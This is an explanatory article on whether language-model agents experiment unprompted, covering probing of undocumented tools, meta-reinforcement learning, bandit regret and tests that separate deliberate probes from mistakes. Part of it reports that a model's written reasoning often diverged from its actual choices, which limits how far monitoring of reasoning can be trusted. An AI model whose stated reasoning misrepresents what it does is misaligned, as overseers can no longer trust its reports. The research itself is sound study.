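# Whether language models learn experimentation and meta-learning strategies unprompted

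## What does it mean for a language model to experiment without being told to?

A language model can act through software that runs the commands it writes and returns the output as text. People now use models this way to edit code, search the web and administer computers. The models often encounter systems for which they have no description or a wrong one. They can cope by experimenting, which means trying something mainly to see what happens. Researchers have begun to ask whether models do this without being told to and, if so, where the habit comes from.

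*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) provides a simple case, in a test environment built to study this behavior. The environment simulates a computer with 28 tools for jobs such as reading files and listing network connections, but it replaces the tools' names with labels like fn_d588 and omits all description of their arguments. If a model calls fn_d588 with no arguments, the call fails, and the error message lists the arguments the tool expects and their types. The model can then make a second call with arguments of the right types, and the output begins to show what the tool does. For 19 of the 28 tools, one failed call and one valid call are enough to get an informative response. The other nine take no arguments and give one on the first call.

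Undocumented tools are fairly common outside the laboratory, although Toh and colleagues describe their scrambling as a worst case. Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *OpaqueToolsBench*, point to old company systems that depend on unwritten knowledge, open marketplaces where the quality of tool descriptions varies widely, and search engines, whose developers cannot predict the results of every query.

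An *agent* is a language model that acts in steps, choosing an action and reading the result each time. The *environment* is whatever the agent acts on and gets responses from, such as the simulated computer above or a game. The *scaffold* is the program between the model and the environment that supplies the model's prompt, its tools and the record of its past steps. An *attempt* is one run at a task from start to finish, which papers often call an "episode" or "trial". *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the scaffold and the model together.

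The empty call is a *probe*, useful only for the information its result provides. Acting to gain information is called *exploration*, as opposed to *exploitation*, which is acting on what one already knows. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2025) illustrates the link between them with a child who plays many rounds of hide-and-seek. She checks unfamiliar spots, even if she isn't curious about them, because knowing them will help her catch more friends later.

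Exploration uses up actions that could have gone to the task. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro completed a series of five tasks in the simulated computer in about 25 actions when the tools had ordinary names, and in about 81 when the names were scrambled. A meaningful name such as read_file is a *semantic cue*, which lets a model guess how a tool works without testing it. Gemini presumably used most of the extra actions to find out what it could have guessed from ordinary names.

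Rentschler and Roberts define exploration as choosing actions "with the aim of acquiring information", but a log of tool calls does not show an agent's aim. An agent that passes the wrong arguments by accident gets the same error message, and the same benefit from it, as one that does so on purpose, so telling the two apart takes specially designed tests.

### Learning in the context and learning in the weights

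The model's weights, the billions of numbers that training sets, do not change between the failed call and the successful one. Only the input differs, because the error message is now part of the text that the model reads before it chooses its next step. A change in behaviour that comes from the input alone is called *in-context learning*, and the effect can be large. In the scrambled environment, the five tasks follow one another in a single session. Toh and colleagues recorded Gemini 3.1 Pro using about 42 actions on the first task and about 6 on the fifth, which takes at least 5.

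Other models do much worse with the same kind of evidence. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models in a tool-calling environment. All six became more likely to write exactly the same call again when the transcript included the failed call and its error message. When the software always chose the most likely next word, the models reproduced the failed call in full on 19% of items, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from the presence of the call in the transcript, and the content of the error message made little difference.

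Weights change during training, and for agents much of that training is *reinforcement learning*. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores what happens with a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In the notation of Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, training tries to maximise

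$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right],$$

which is the expected sum of the rewards $r_t$ over the $T$ steps of an attempt. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For language agents the reward is often just 1 for success and 0 for failure. Information does not appear in the formula. A probe raises the sum only if its result helps the agent later in the same attempt. Training that rewards an agent only for success within a single attempt is *task-only reinforcement learning*.

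*Meta-learning*, or learning to learn, involves two loops. In the outer loop, training changes the model's weights over many tasks. In the inner loop, the model adapts to the task in front of it, and the outer loop favours weights that help it adapt well. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, called the inner loop "in-context learning". *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) notes that the procedure a network runs in context can have a different learning rate, update method and built-in biases from the algorithm that trained it. Knowing how developers trained a model is therefore not enough to predict how it will learn to use an unfamiliar tool.

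*Meta-reinforcement learning* applies the idea to agents. Jiang and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, up to three linked attempts at each training task, and had it write a reflection after each failure. Rewards from later attempts counted towards the actions of earlier ones. If the task is to find something in an unknown place, the best policy under this scheme is usually to explore in the first attempt and go straight to the target in the second. That policy is itself a way of learning, which the outer loop stores in the weights and the agent then carries out in context.

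Some researchers doubt that in-context adaptation should be called curiosity. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) distinguish interaction-level exploration, in which actions and inputs vary while the model remains a fixed function, from model-level adaptation, in which the prediction mechanism itself improves. They treat in-context learning as a boundary case. They grant that a model's predictions improve as it gathers observations, but argue that it does not choose actions based on where it would learn most, and that the improvement disappears once the observations no longer fit in the text the model can read.

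The point about forgetting is right for a bare model, though a scaffold with lasting memory can reduce the problem. The claim about choice of action matters most, and it is an empirical one. An agent that sends an empty call because the error will be useful is choosing its action for what it can learn. Amayuelas and colleagues themselves say that when the relevant computation may be inside a network, we should conclude only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity, not that it is absent.

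### Three meanings of "unprompted"

When someone reports that a model experimented unprompted, the word can mean any of the following:

- *No instruction:* nothing in the agent's input at test time asked it to explore.
- *No reward:* training never paid the model for exploring as such.
- *No demonstrations:* the training data contained no examples of exploration to imitate.

A behaviour can meet the condition on instructions but fail another, such as the condition on reward. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) listed checkpoints for several text-based environments, such as places an agent could reach and objects it could use. Their training alternated between runs where the agent earned reward for completing a task and runs where it had no task and its reward was the fraction of checkpoints it had discovered. Suppose a model trained this way later receives an ordinary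 task, with no request to explore, and looks around before starting. Nobody instructed it to do so, but its developers had rewarded it for exploring during training.

*Learning to Explore* (2026) goes further. It explicitly prompts the model to explore during training and also rewards exploratory actions, arguing that the instruction is too weak when success and failure are the only signals.

Demonstrations, like rewards, can teach a model to explore. Jiang and colleagues cite Tajwar and colleagues (2025), who trained models on recorded runs from a range of environments to teach them the exploration strategies in those runs. A model trained this way may probe a new environment even when its prompt doesn't suggest it. But the model is still reproducing a pattern that its trainers showed it, and Jiang and colleagues object that such data limits a model to imitation.

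Probably no language model can strictly meet the condition on demonstrations. The text used in initial training surely includes programmers' terminal sessions, forum answers and bug reports in which people run a command with no arguments to see the usage message. But researchers can keep demonstrations out of later training. Rentschler and Roberts came close to meeting all three conditions in this looser sense. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, to choose among three slot machines with unknown odds. They rewarded it only for winnings, with no bonus for exploring, and trained it on randomly made choices, so the data held no skilled exploration to copy. The agent earned more than a standard exploration algorithm, though it was helped by the random play that the experimenters put in its context before each test.

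The instruction condition is also easy to misapply, because instructions can come from the scaffold. Hallinan and colleagues built a system in which an agent tries out poorly documented tools, a second model studies the logs and rewrites the tools' descriptions, and the cycle repeats. The system learns about the tools by trial and error, but people wrote the loop that organises the trials. In the opening case, readers cannot tell whether the agents' basic prompt included an instruction to explore, because the *ScrambleToolBench* paper does not print it.

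"Unprompted" is most useful when it means that the model is given no instructions to experiment at test time, including in its scaffold, and when rewards and demonstrations are reported separately. An experimenter can read and vary the instructions, but usually can't do the same with the full training history of a commercial model.

### Being able to explore and tending to explore

Varying the instructions also shows the difference between what a model can do when asked and what it does without being asked. The clearest measurements are in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026). Engländer, Althammer and colleagues used Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out through the command line. They placed a file with the complete solution in the agent's working directory and counted how often gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, did anything with it.

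With a basic prompt, the agent did so in 23% of attempts. An added instruction to begin by exploring the environment raised the figure to 29%, and an instruction to investigate every file it discovered raised it to 37%. With an instruction to look for the solution file and run it, the figure was 95%.

The gap between 23% and 95% reflects the difference between tendency and ability, but the 95% figure is limited evidence that a model can explore, because running a file named in the prompt only requires following an instruction. Another condition in the same study is a better indication of latent ability. When the file first appeared in the agent's output, the experimenters inserted a message asking whether any of its observations might be relevant to the task. The message did not name the file, but use of the file rose from 37% to 53%.

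Engländer and colleagues used the prompt about investigating every file as their default for Terminal-Bench, so their main result of 37% for gpt-oss-120b describes an agent that had already been encouraged to investigate. The figure for uninstructed behaviour is 23%.

A model can also lack the ability to explore. Ye and colleagues gave agents no task except to explore freely for up to 100 steps, and measured how many checkpoints they found. Agents trained only on tasks often stopped early or kept returning to the same few things. A model that explores badly when asked probably needs different training, whereas a sentence in the prompt may fix much of the problem for a model that can explore but seldom does.

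Whether agents probe their surroundings without being told to is therefore a separate question from what causes them to do it. The first question includes which models do it, how often and on what tasks. On the second, a model may have learned a general way of learning, which it would carry to tasks unlike any in its training, or the cause may lie in the prompt, in familiar names or in the design of the task. The environment with scrambled tools, for example, leaves out every argument definition, so an agent that calls the tools at all will soon get error messages listing the missing arguments. Failed calls followed by correct ones are easy to find there, but they don't show how much of the behaviour is due to the model.

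## Why would training produce experimentation that nobody asked for?

Training could plausibly produce unrequested experimentation in two ways. Language models first learn to predict human-written text, and a lot of that text describes people debugging programs and running tests, so a model may pick up the habit by imitation. Many models then go through reinforcement learning. If an experiment leads to a rewarded success within the same attempt at a task, the algorithm reinforces the experiment along with the other steps.

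### Imitation

People who post on programming forums often change one line, run the program again and report the result. A model that predicts such text well has to predict tests as well as answers. It is less clear whether the model learns how to experiment or only what written accounts of experiments look like. Judea Pearl, a pioneer of causal inference, has argued that systems trained on the statistics of observed data can learn only associations, whatever objective they optimise.

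In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues quote that argument and offer a counterexample. Their agent, a neural network but not a language model, faced a system of five variables, A to E, with different causal links each time. It had five steps to set variables and watch what else changed, and then had to make one named variable as large as possible.

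During training the agent only learned to predict the moves of an expert program, which set each variable in turn, worked out how the variables were linked and took the best action. The variable D did not influence the variable E, even indirectly, in any of the training systems. At test time the agent acted for itself in systems where the strongest influence on E ran through D, and it still earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value. Agents that could only watch the variables did much worse.

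The experimenting also carried over to new cases. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked five as relevant, and the agent learned to test each of those five once and leave the rest alone, even for sets of five that it had never seen the expert test. Variety in the training data mattered a great deal. The main experiment used 1,277 causal structures. With 428, the agent did less well on new structures, and with 195 it did poorly.

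Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and no training beyond text prediction. In the test game, an object earned a reward if it was unique in one particular feature (colour, shape or texture), and the player had to alter objects to find out which feature mattered. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which the feature that mattered was always one of the same two. Chinchilla could then solve games in which the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

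This is evidence that text prediction alone can enable a model to follow a demonstrated experimental procedure and draw the right conclusion from a new result. The experimentation wasn't unprompted, though, because the prompt demonstrated the whole procedure, and the researchers had picked the best of ten candidate prompts.

Lampinen and colleagues argue that text about experiments is more than observational data, because it records what happened when somebody intervened, and a reader can learn from that without intervening. This is a good answer to the claim that imitation could never work. But imitation may work less well on ordinary text. The expert program experimented every time and tested everything relevant, whereas manuals and code repositories mostly show correct calls by people who already knew the format. A model that imitates those will presumably guess confidently when it should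 run a test.

### Reward

Suppose a tool accepts one of four formats, all equally likely, and nothing in its name or description shows which. A wrong guess ends the attempt and returns only the word "failed". A call with no arguments returns an error that reveals the format.

If an attempt allows two calls and an empty call doesn't end it, an agent that probes first with an empty call always succeeds, while one that guesses succeeds a quarter of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewards only task success therefore favours probing, even if nobody asks for exploration or rewards it separately. The agent must still make an empty call occasionally during training, because the algorithm can reinforce only what the agent does. Those first probes probably come from imitation.

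Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, built a very similar problem out of eleven slot machines, with five pulls per attempt. Nine machines paid 1 and one paid 5, and the position of the good machine changed from one attempt to the next. The eleventh never paid more than 1, but its payout showed which machine was the good one, so 0.2 meant machine 2. On the first pull, the eleventh machine paid 0.55 on average, while each of the others paid 1.4.

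The trained network pulled the eleventh machine first and the good one from then on. That strategy earns 20.55 on average. An agent that tries the other ten machines one by one, and stays with the good one if it finds it, earns about 11.

The network was recurrent, meaning it carried an internal state from one step to the next that it could use as memory. Wang and colleagues froze the weights before testing, so everything the network learned about a new set of machines was held in that state. When they removed the reward from its input in simpler slot-machine tasks, its performance fell to chance.

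The networks learned strategies suited to the kind of problem they had trained on. Those trained on pairs of machines with linked odds did worse when the odds were independent, and those trained on independent odds failed to exploit the links.

In Wang and colleagues' task, the agent probed and benefited from the probe within the same attempt. A probe is harder to justify when it uses up the attempt. Suppose the tool with four formats now allows one call per attempt, and the agent gets two attempts, with the same format required in both. Success in the first attempt is worth 1, success in the second is worth $g$, and the series stops at the first success.

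An agent that guesses is right straight away with probability 1/4. If it is wrong, it has three formats left and picks the right one with probability 1/3, so the second attempt adds $\tfrac34\times\tfrac13\times g=\tfrac{g}{4}$. An agent that makes an empty call gets nothing from the first attempt and is certain to succeed in the second. Probing first is the better strategy when

$$g>\tfrac14+\tfrac{g}{4},\quad\text{that is, when}\quad g>\tfrac13 .$$

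Training that scores each attempt alone sets $g$ to 0. The empty call is then worth nothing and the guess is worth 1/4, so the algorithm will push the agent towards guessing. Training over linked attempts can push it towards the empty call instead, and Jiang and colleagues multiply the value of each later attempt by 0.6. How large $g$ must be depends on the rules. If the second attempt goes ahead even after a success, an agent that guessed right can reuse the format. Guessing is then worth $\tfrac14+\tfrac{g}{2}$, and the empty call is worth more only if $g$ exceeds 1/2.

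Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) introduced this kind of training in *RL²* at about the same time as Wang and colleagues. They also used a recurrent network, kept its internal state from one attempt to the next, and trained it on the total reward over all attempts at a problem. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that maximising this total implicitly requires the network to explore early and quickly.

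In one test, the network had two attempts to find a target in an unfamiliar maze. Successful first attempts took 52 steps on average, and successful second attempts took 39. The network sometimes did not retain the target's location and kept searching, and the results varied greatly between training runs.

Duan and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with imitating an expert. With 50 slot machines and 500 pulls, their network trained by reinforcement learning earned 439 on average, against 464 for the Gittins index, a classical method for such problems. They then trained a network of the same design to imitate the Gittins index, and it matched that method's performance. The network could evidently carry out the better strategy, but reinforcement learning hadn't produced it.

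### What else reward needs

Exploration helps an agent only if it can act on what it finds. Rentschler and Roberts, whose fine-tuned Llama model learned to choose among slot machines, list three conditions for exploration to arise from reward alone. Problems must recur, the agent must remember earlier rounds, and training must credit earlier choices for later rewards.

The researchers removed the conditions one at a time and scored the model on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is play with full knowledge of the odds. The model scored 0.70 when the odds stayed the same for 30 rounds on average, and 0.04 when they changed after every round. Cutting its memory from 1,024 tokens (the word fragments a model reads) to 32 lowered the score to about 0.

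The result was different in the third condition, where later rounds were worth nothing ($g=0$). The model explored slot machines about as well as before. In a grid game that took several moves, its score fell from 0.67 to 0.41, so the model probably still explored somewhat there too.

Rentschler and Roberts suggest that when the model has little evidence, its estimates of the payouts vary almost at random, so by choosing the highest estimate it ends up trying the plausible machines in turn. They call this pseudo-Thompson sampling, after Thompson sampling, a standard method that picks each option with a probability equal to the chance that it is the best. They say the mechanism still lacks a theoretical basis.

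Their result shows that some exploration can appear without credit for later attempts, but it doesn't explain why an agent would make an empty call. Random variation may lead an agent to try different formats, since any of them could be right, but an empty call that uses up the attempt has no chance of being right. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, ordinary Thompson sampling searched among the ten machines that might pay 5 and made no use of the machine that would have revealed which one did.

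Even a large $g$ may not make probing worthwhile. Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, point out that some probes increase reward only if the agent reliably uses the information. Suppose an agent that has seen the right format uses it correctly with probability $u$. Probing first is then worth $ug$, and with $g=0.6$ it beats guessing only if $u$ is above two-thirds. Early in training $u$ may be lower, in which case the algorithm discourages probing, and an agent that has stopped probing gets no practice in using the results.

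Norman and Clune showed this happening with a set of slot machines in which the first machine always paid more than the average but less than the best. A network trained as in *RL²* earned 56, while their own method earned 128. Their method trains one policy to explore and scores it only by how well a second policy does using what the first one found. It combines the two policies after training.

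The trap is probably less serious for a language model, which can usually read an error message before any reinforcement learning starts. It may still matter for weak models, such as the small ones in *Feedback That Backfires* that tended to repeat a failed call.

Another remedy is to ignore rewards earned during exploration. Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, set the reward from designated exploratory attempts to zero. In the four-format example, only the second attempt would then count. Probing first would be worth 1 and guessing twice 1/2, so probing would always be the better choice.

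They tested the idea in a grid game whose rules changed from one problem to the next. Networks trained as in *RL²* repeatedly found a single goal and then stopped exploring, while the modified version achieved the best final scores. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes the drawback that the algorithm has fewer rewards to learn from.

### When is it better to fail on purpose?

A plausible guess might succeed, but one reason to fail deliberately instead is that the failure may reveal more. With $n$ equally likely formats instead of four, the threshold for $g$ becomes $1/(n-1)$, which is only 1/9 for ten formats. With two formats, a wrong guess identifies the right format as surely as an empty call does, so the threshold is 1 and probing can never do better than guessing.

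The wording of error messages matters for the same reason. If every failed call returned the expected format, the agent should start with a plausible guess, because it would learn as much from a wrong guess as from an empty call, and a quarter of the time the guess would complete the task.

Guessing is also more worthwhile when a tool's name is familiar. Suppose the name makes one format more likely than the others, with probability $q$, and the other three are equally likely. Probing first is then better when $g>3q/(2+q)$. With $g=0.6$, this requires $q<0.5$. An agent that probes tools with scrambled names and guesses at familiar ones may therefore be following a single sensible policy.

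The other reason to fail on purpose is that a wrong guess may do harm. If wrong guesses no longer end the attempt and the agent has plenty of calls, it can guess first, make an empty call if the guess fails, and always succeed in the end. Making the empty call first saves half a call on average, but a reward of 1 for success doesn't depend on the number of calls. If a wrong guess deletes the wrong files, though, making the empty call first is clearly better. Training will teach this only if the reward takes the damage into account, because a program that checks only whether the task was completed gives careful and careless agents the same score.

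An empty call isn't always safe, either. Nine of the 28 tools in *ScrambleToolBench* take no arguments, so an empty call runs them. That does no harm in a simulation, but an agent that had learned to start with empty calls could damage a real system.

### Is long reasoning the same kind of learning?

Many current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and developers train this with reinforcement learning too. Setlur, Qu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizing LLM test-time compute involves solving a meta-RL problem* that developers should treat such training as a meta-reinforcement learning problem. They say current training teaches models what to answer, and propose changing the objective so that models learn how to find an answer. They treat each question as a new task and each stretch of reasoning as an attempt at it. A failed line of argument or a check that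 exposes an error can help the model improve the next stretch, much as an error message helps an agent with its next call. If this is right, training on mathematics could teach a model to explore.

Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, turn the idea into a measurement. They interrupt a model after each stretch of reasoning, make it answer at once, and compare its chance of being right with the best achievable chance. In simplified notation, the total shortfall over $k$ stretches is

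$$\Delta_k=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\left(J_j^{*}-J_j\right)\right],$$

where $J_j$ is the model's chance of success after $j$ stretches and $J_j^{*}$ is the best chance that a model fine-tuned from the same base could have at that point. If the model makes good use of its reasoning, the total grows slowly.

Models derived from DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest openly available reasoning models at the time, did not make steady progress by this measure. On harder questions, stopping their reasoning early, sampling several answers and taking the most common one often worked better than letting them continue.

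Qu and colleagues then added a reward for each stretch that raised the chance of success. Accuracy improved about two to three times as much as it did with a reward for only the final answer. But this bonus comes close to rewarding the model for gathering information, so a habit of exploring learned from it would not count as unrewarded.

Rewarding only the final answer may be enough to produce experimentation under some conditions. In a blog post, Setlur and Kumar say that when problems are narrow and the limit on response length is tight, reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what a model can already do, by finding an answer that works and making it more likely. They think it can produce new strategies when the model has separate skills to combine, such as proposing a solution and checking it, and when longer combinations of these skills succeed more often.

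*e3* (Setlur, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiments behind this. If a model fails each independent try with probability $p$ and always recognises a correct answer, its chance of failing after $k$ tries is $p^k$, which shrinks quickly as $k$ grows. If it can't tell right answers from wrong ones, more tries help little.

The paper compares Llama 3.2 3B's performance on two tasks. The first was to combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target, where checking a proposal is much easier than finding one. After training, the model kept improving when its reasoning could be 8 to 16 times as long as in training. The second was multiplying long numbers, which the model was poor at checking, and 16 times the computation raised accuracy by at most 2%. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on worked multiplications that included checks, extra reasoning helped on this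 task too.

These results all come from one overlapping group of researchers and mostly from small models, but the analogy with experimenting is reasonable. Reasoning and experimenting differ in where the information comes from. When a model reasons without tools, only the text it has written changes, and Setlur, Qu and colleagues describe the dynamics as known and deterministic. The model can work out consequences of what it already knows, but it gains much only if it is better at checking than at proposing. An external environment can supply facts the model cannot work out, and it also checks the model's proposals.

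In the four-format example, reasoning can't raise the chance of a correct guess above 1/4, but one empty call is enough to identify the right format. Calls can also be riskier than reasoning, because a model can abandon a bad line of reasoning and lose only some tokens, but it can't always undo a bad call. Reinforcement learning on mathematics may teach a model to doubt its first answer and check it, but it doesn't give the model practice in deciding when to stop thinking and try something.

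## How can a deliberate probe be told from an ordinary mistake?

A deliberate probe and a mistake can look identical in a log. Telling them apart requires evidence about what the agent could have known before the call and how it would have reacted to other results.

The three conditions below are a new synthesis, not an established test. An action counts as a deliberate probe if:

1. the agent had reason to expect no direct gain from it;
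2. its possible results would separate live hypotheses, meaning ones that the agent's evidence had not yet ruled out;
3. the agent's later actions depend on the result.

The conditions concern the agent's information and behaviour, and leave open whether a model has anything like a conscious purpose.

Information theory offers a way to measure how well an action separates hypotheses. If $H$ is the unknown fact and $O$ is the result of action $a$, the expected fall in uncertainty is

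$$I(H;O\mid a)=\mathcal{H}(H)-\mathbb{E}_{o}\left[\mathcal{H}(H\mid o)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy, measured in bits. Take the tool with four equally likely formats, which starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. An empty call whose error reveals the format removes all 2 bits. A guess that returns only success or "failed" removes about 0.81 bits on average. Repeating a wrong guess removes none.

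### Four cases

With the four-format tool, an *empty call* meets all three conditions if the agent knows that the tool needs an argument and then uses the format it learns. Empty calls are harder to interpret in the scrambled environment that Toh and colleagues built. Some of its tools take no arguments, so an agent may make its first few empty calls in the hope that they will work. An empty call is better evidence of probing when the agent has reason to think an argument is missing, for example because the tool's description mentions a file to read but not how to specify it.

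A typing error fails the condition on gain because an agent that writes "pth" instead of "path" expects the call to work. The agent may still read the error message and correct itself, which meets the condition on later actions. Such recoveries are easy to count in a log, but they only show that an agent can learn from a failure, not that it sought the failure deliberately.

A *random retry* usually fails the other two conditions. In a household game that Ye and colleagues used, one agent tried to cool a mug with a fridge while standing somewhere else. It got the message "Nothing happens" and sent the same command in each of its last five steps. The repeats could not distinguish between hypotheses, and the agent ignored their results. Another agent got the same message when it tried to examine a book lying on a bed. It picked the book up and later examined it successfully. Its prompt included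 an instruction to try different actions, so the behaviour was not unprompted, but its next steps did fit the result.

Some retries are sensible without being probes. In one version of the scrambled environment, 15% of valid calls time out at random, so an agent that repeats a timed-out call has an 85% chance of getting the output it originally wanted.

A routine test run can meet all three conditions. Running a program's tests doesn't fix the program, the outcome distinguishes a fix that works from one that doesn't, and a careful agent goes back to work if a test fails. An agent that submits its work whatever the tests show is running them as a ritual. The log of a successful run looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking at runs where a test fails.

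The condition on later actions concerns what the agent would have done after a different result, but a log generally contains only the result it got. To test the condition, an experimenter can stop the agent just after its call, restart it several times from that point with different error messages, and compare what it does next.

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, ran a similar test with slot-machine problems. They gave GPT-3.5 and several standard algorithms 50 prepared histories of 30 choices each and recorded the next choice. The results were hard to interpret. One of the algorithms, UCB (upper confidence bound), favours options it has tried less often. It picked a least-tried option 46% of the time when the histories were random, but only 9% when UCB itself had produced them. Even a good explorer may visibly explore only at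 certain moments, so it is safer to classify a pattern of actions than a single choice.

### Controls that test intent

Suppose an agent often sends empty calls. It may want the error message, or it may simply be getting the calls wrong. It may also have a fixed habit of starting with an empty call, regardless of whether it needs the information. The three explanations predict different responses to changes in the environment:

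| Change | Seeking information | Fixed habit | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every error reads only "failed" | Empty calls become rare after the first few | No change | No change, or more |
| The prompt includes full documentation | Empty calls become rare | No change | Empty calls become rare |
| Failing costs more, and the agent can look up the format cheaply | The agent looks it up | No change | Little change |

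An experiment can tell probes, mistakes and habits apart by both giving the agent documentation and making error messages uninformative. Documentation alone can't separate probes from mistakes, because both should disappear when the agent knows the right format, and uninformative errors alone can't separate habits from mistakes.

The agent has to discover that the errors are uninformative, so its first few empty calls after the change are weak evidence. The experimenter could announce the change in the prompt, but that would draw attention to error messages. Counting empty calls is also better than counting all failures, because an agent that has stopped probing will probably guess wrong more often without useful errors, and its total failures may rise.

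Penalizing failed calls can have the opposite of the intended effect. If the agent has to use the four-format tool and can make unlimited calls, an empty call leads to exactly one failure, while guessing leads to 1.5 on average. A rational agent would therefore probe more if every failed call were penalized. This is why the version in the table adds an easy way to look up the format.

Published experiments contain parts of this design. Toh and colleagues restored the tools' ordinary names as a control. With those names, Gemini 3.1 Pro used barely more than the minimum number of actions, so it had almost entirely stopped exploring. An information-seeking agent would do this, but so would an agent that had merely been making mistakes.

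*ToolSandbox* (2024), a test of tool use, varies the documentation more finely. It can replace a tool name such as send_message with messages_0, or remove the summary of what a tool does or the explanation of its arguments. These changes were meant to measure the effect on accuracy, but they could also show whether unfamiliar names or missing argument descriptions lead an agent to probe.

Toh and colleagues also discouraged exploration in some tasks by having a particular command start a countdown of ten actions. If the agent hasn't finished by then, the environment resets and changes the values the agent had found. Given this countdown, Gemini 3.5 Flash once wrote that it "must avoid all diagnostic or exploratory calls" and finished in three actions. However, the countdown penalises every extra action, whether or not that action fails.

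Their error messages stay informative throughout. The random timeouts are the closest thing to an uninformative error, but they affect only correct calls. *Feedback That Backfires* studied only how an error message's content affects what small models do after a failure. The missing test would check whether that content also affects how often they risk a failure.

Another useful control is to remove chance by setting the model's *temperature* to zero. Temperature determines how randomly the model picks its next word, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran many of their tests at zero to isolate what they call "deliberate" exploration. If an agent's strange calls disappear at zero, they were probably mistakes caused by random sampling. Engländer and colleagues left solution files where agents would find them and tested five temperatures from 0 to 1.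 The temperature hardly affected how often gpt-oss-120b used the files.

### How far can written reasoning be trusted?

A researcher could look through a model's written reasoning for a sentence like "I'll call this with no arguments to see what it needs." If the sentence comes before the call, it is some evidence that the model expected the call to fail and made it to see the error, though a model's actions do not always follow from its reasoning.

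The clearest measurement comes from Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*. They asked Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, to play a slot-machine game using UCB, which picks the option $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q_t(a)+C\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_t(a)}}.$$

Here $Q_t(a)$ is the option's average payoff so far, $N_t(a)$ is the number of times the agent has tried it, $t$ is the round, and $C$ sets the size of the uncertainty bonus. The model had to write out the algorithm, calculate the values and act on them. It identified the right option in its reasoning 87% of the time. But when its reasoning was correct, it chose that option only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it chose the best of the options it had already tried. Someone who read only the reasoning would have greatly overestimated how much the model explored.

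*When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a looser but still useful link between a model's explanations and its choices. The study trained Qwen 2.5 7B, another open model, with a reward for making the same choice as UCB. After training on one type of game, the model wrote down a formula resembling UCB's in 98% of its explanations. Unlike in UCB, the bonus in this formula depended only on how often the model had tried an option and did not grow as the rounds went by. An agent using that formula can abandon an option for good after a few bad results. The formula predicted the model's choices better than real UCB did, so the explanations revealed something about its strategy. They were incomplete, partly because the model often got the arithmetic wrong. When it departed from its own formula, it picked the option with the highest average more than 86% of the time.

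Both studies used fairly small models that newer ones have overtaken, and some of the mismatch may come from weak arithmetic. Toh and colleagues provide transcripts from newer models, but only for a few chosen cases. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote that it would avoid exploratory calls, and it did. Qwen 3.6 27B was less reliable. The environment had reassigned a label that used to run a file search, but Qwen kept calling it and getting empty results. Each time, it wrote down a new idea, such as that the file's name might end in a number. This reads like experimentation, and the calls did test ideas about the file name, but none tested the more important possibility that the label no longer ran the same tool.

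Researchers also draw conclusions from what a model leaves out of its reasoning. Engländer and colleagues examined whether agents that saw a solution file but didn't use it had suspected a trap. They had another model, GLM-4.7, sort each attempt into one of five categories based on the agent's reasoning and actions in the three turns after each sighting. GLM-4.7 classified no attempts as showing suspicion, and the researchers checked 50 of its classifications by hand. In most attempts, the reasoning never mentioned the solution or mentioned it only in passing.

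This is good evidence that the agents did not state suspicion of a trap as a reason for avoiding the file. It is weaker evidence for the researchers' conclusion that the agents did not register the file as relevant, because a model can presumably consider something without writing about it. Their other results also support that conclusion. Agents used the file more often when allowed more reasoning, which would be odd if they were avoiding it on purpose. Renaming the file README.md, which agents routinely open, made almost no difference.

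A model's written reasoning is most useful as a source of predictions about its later behavior. For example, if a model writes that it is making an empty call to see the error, it should stop making such calls once the errors become uninformative. If it continues, the reason it gave was wrong or incomplete.

### Measures for repeated choices

The slot-machine problems of the earlier sections are *multi-armed bandits*, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among $K$ options with unknown average payoffs. The standard measure of performance is *regret*, the amount the agent can expect to lose by not choosing the best option every time. If $\mu^{*}$ is the best option's average payoff and $\mu_{a_t}$ is that of the option chosen in round $t$, regret after $T$ rounds is

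$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\mu^{*}-\mu_{a_t}\right).$$

In the main problem that Krishnamurthy and colleagues used, one option gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and each of the other four does so with probability 0.4. An agent that picks a worse option in 30 of 100 rounds has a regret of $30\times0.2=6$.

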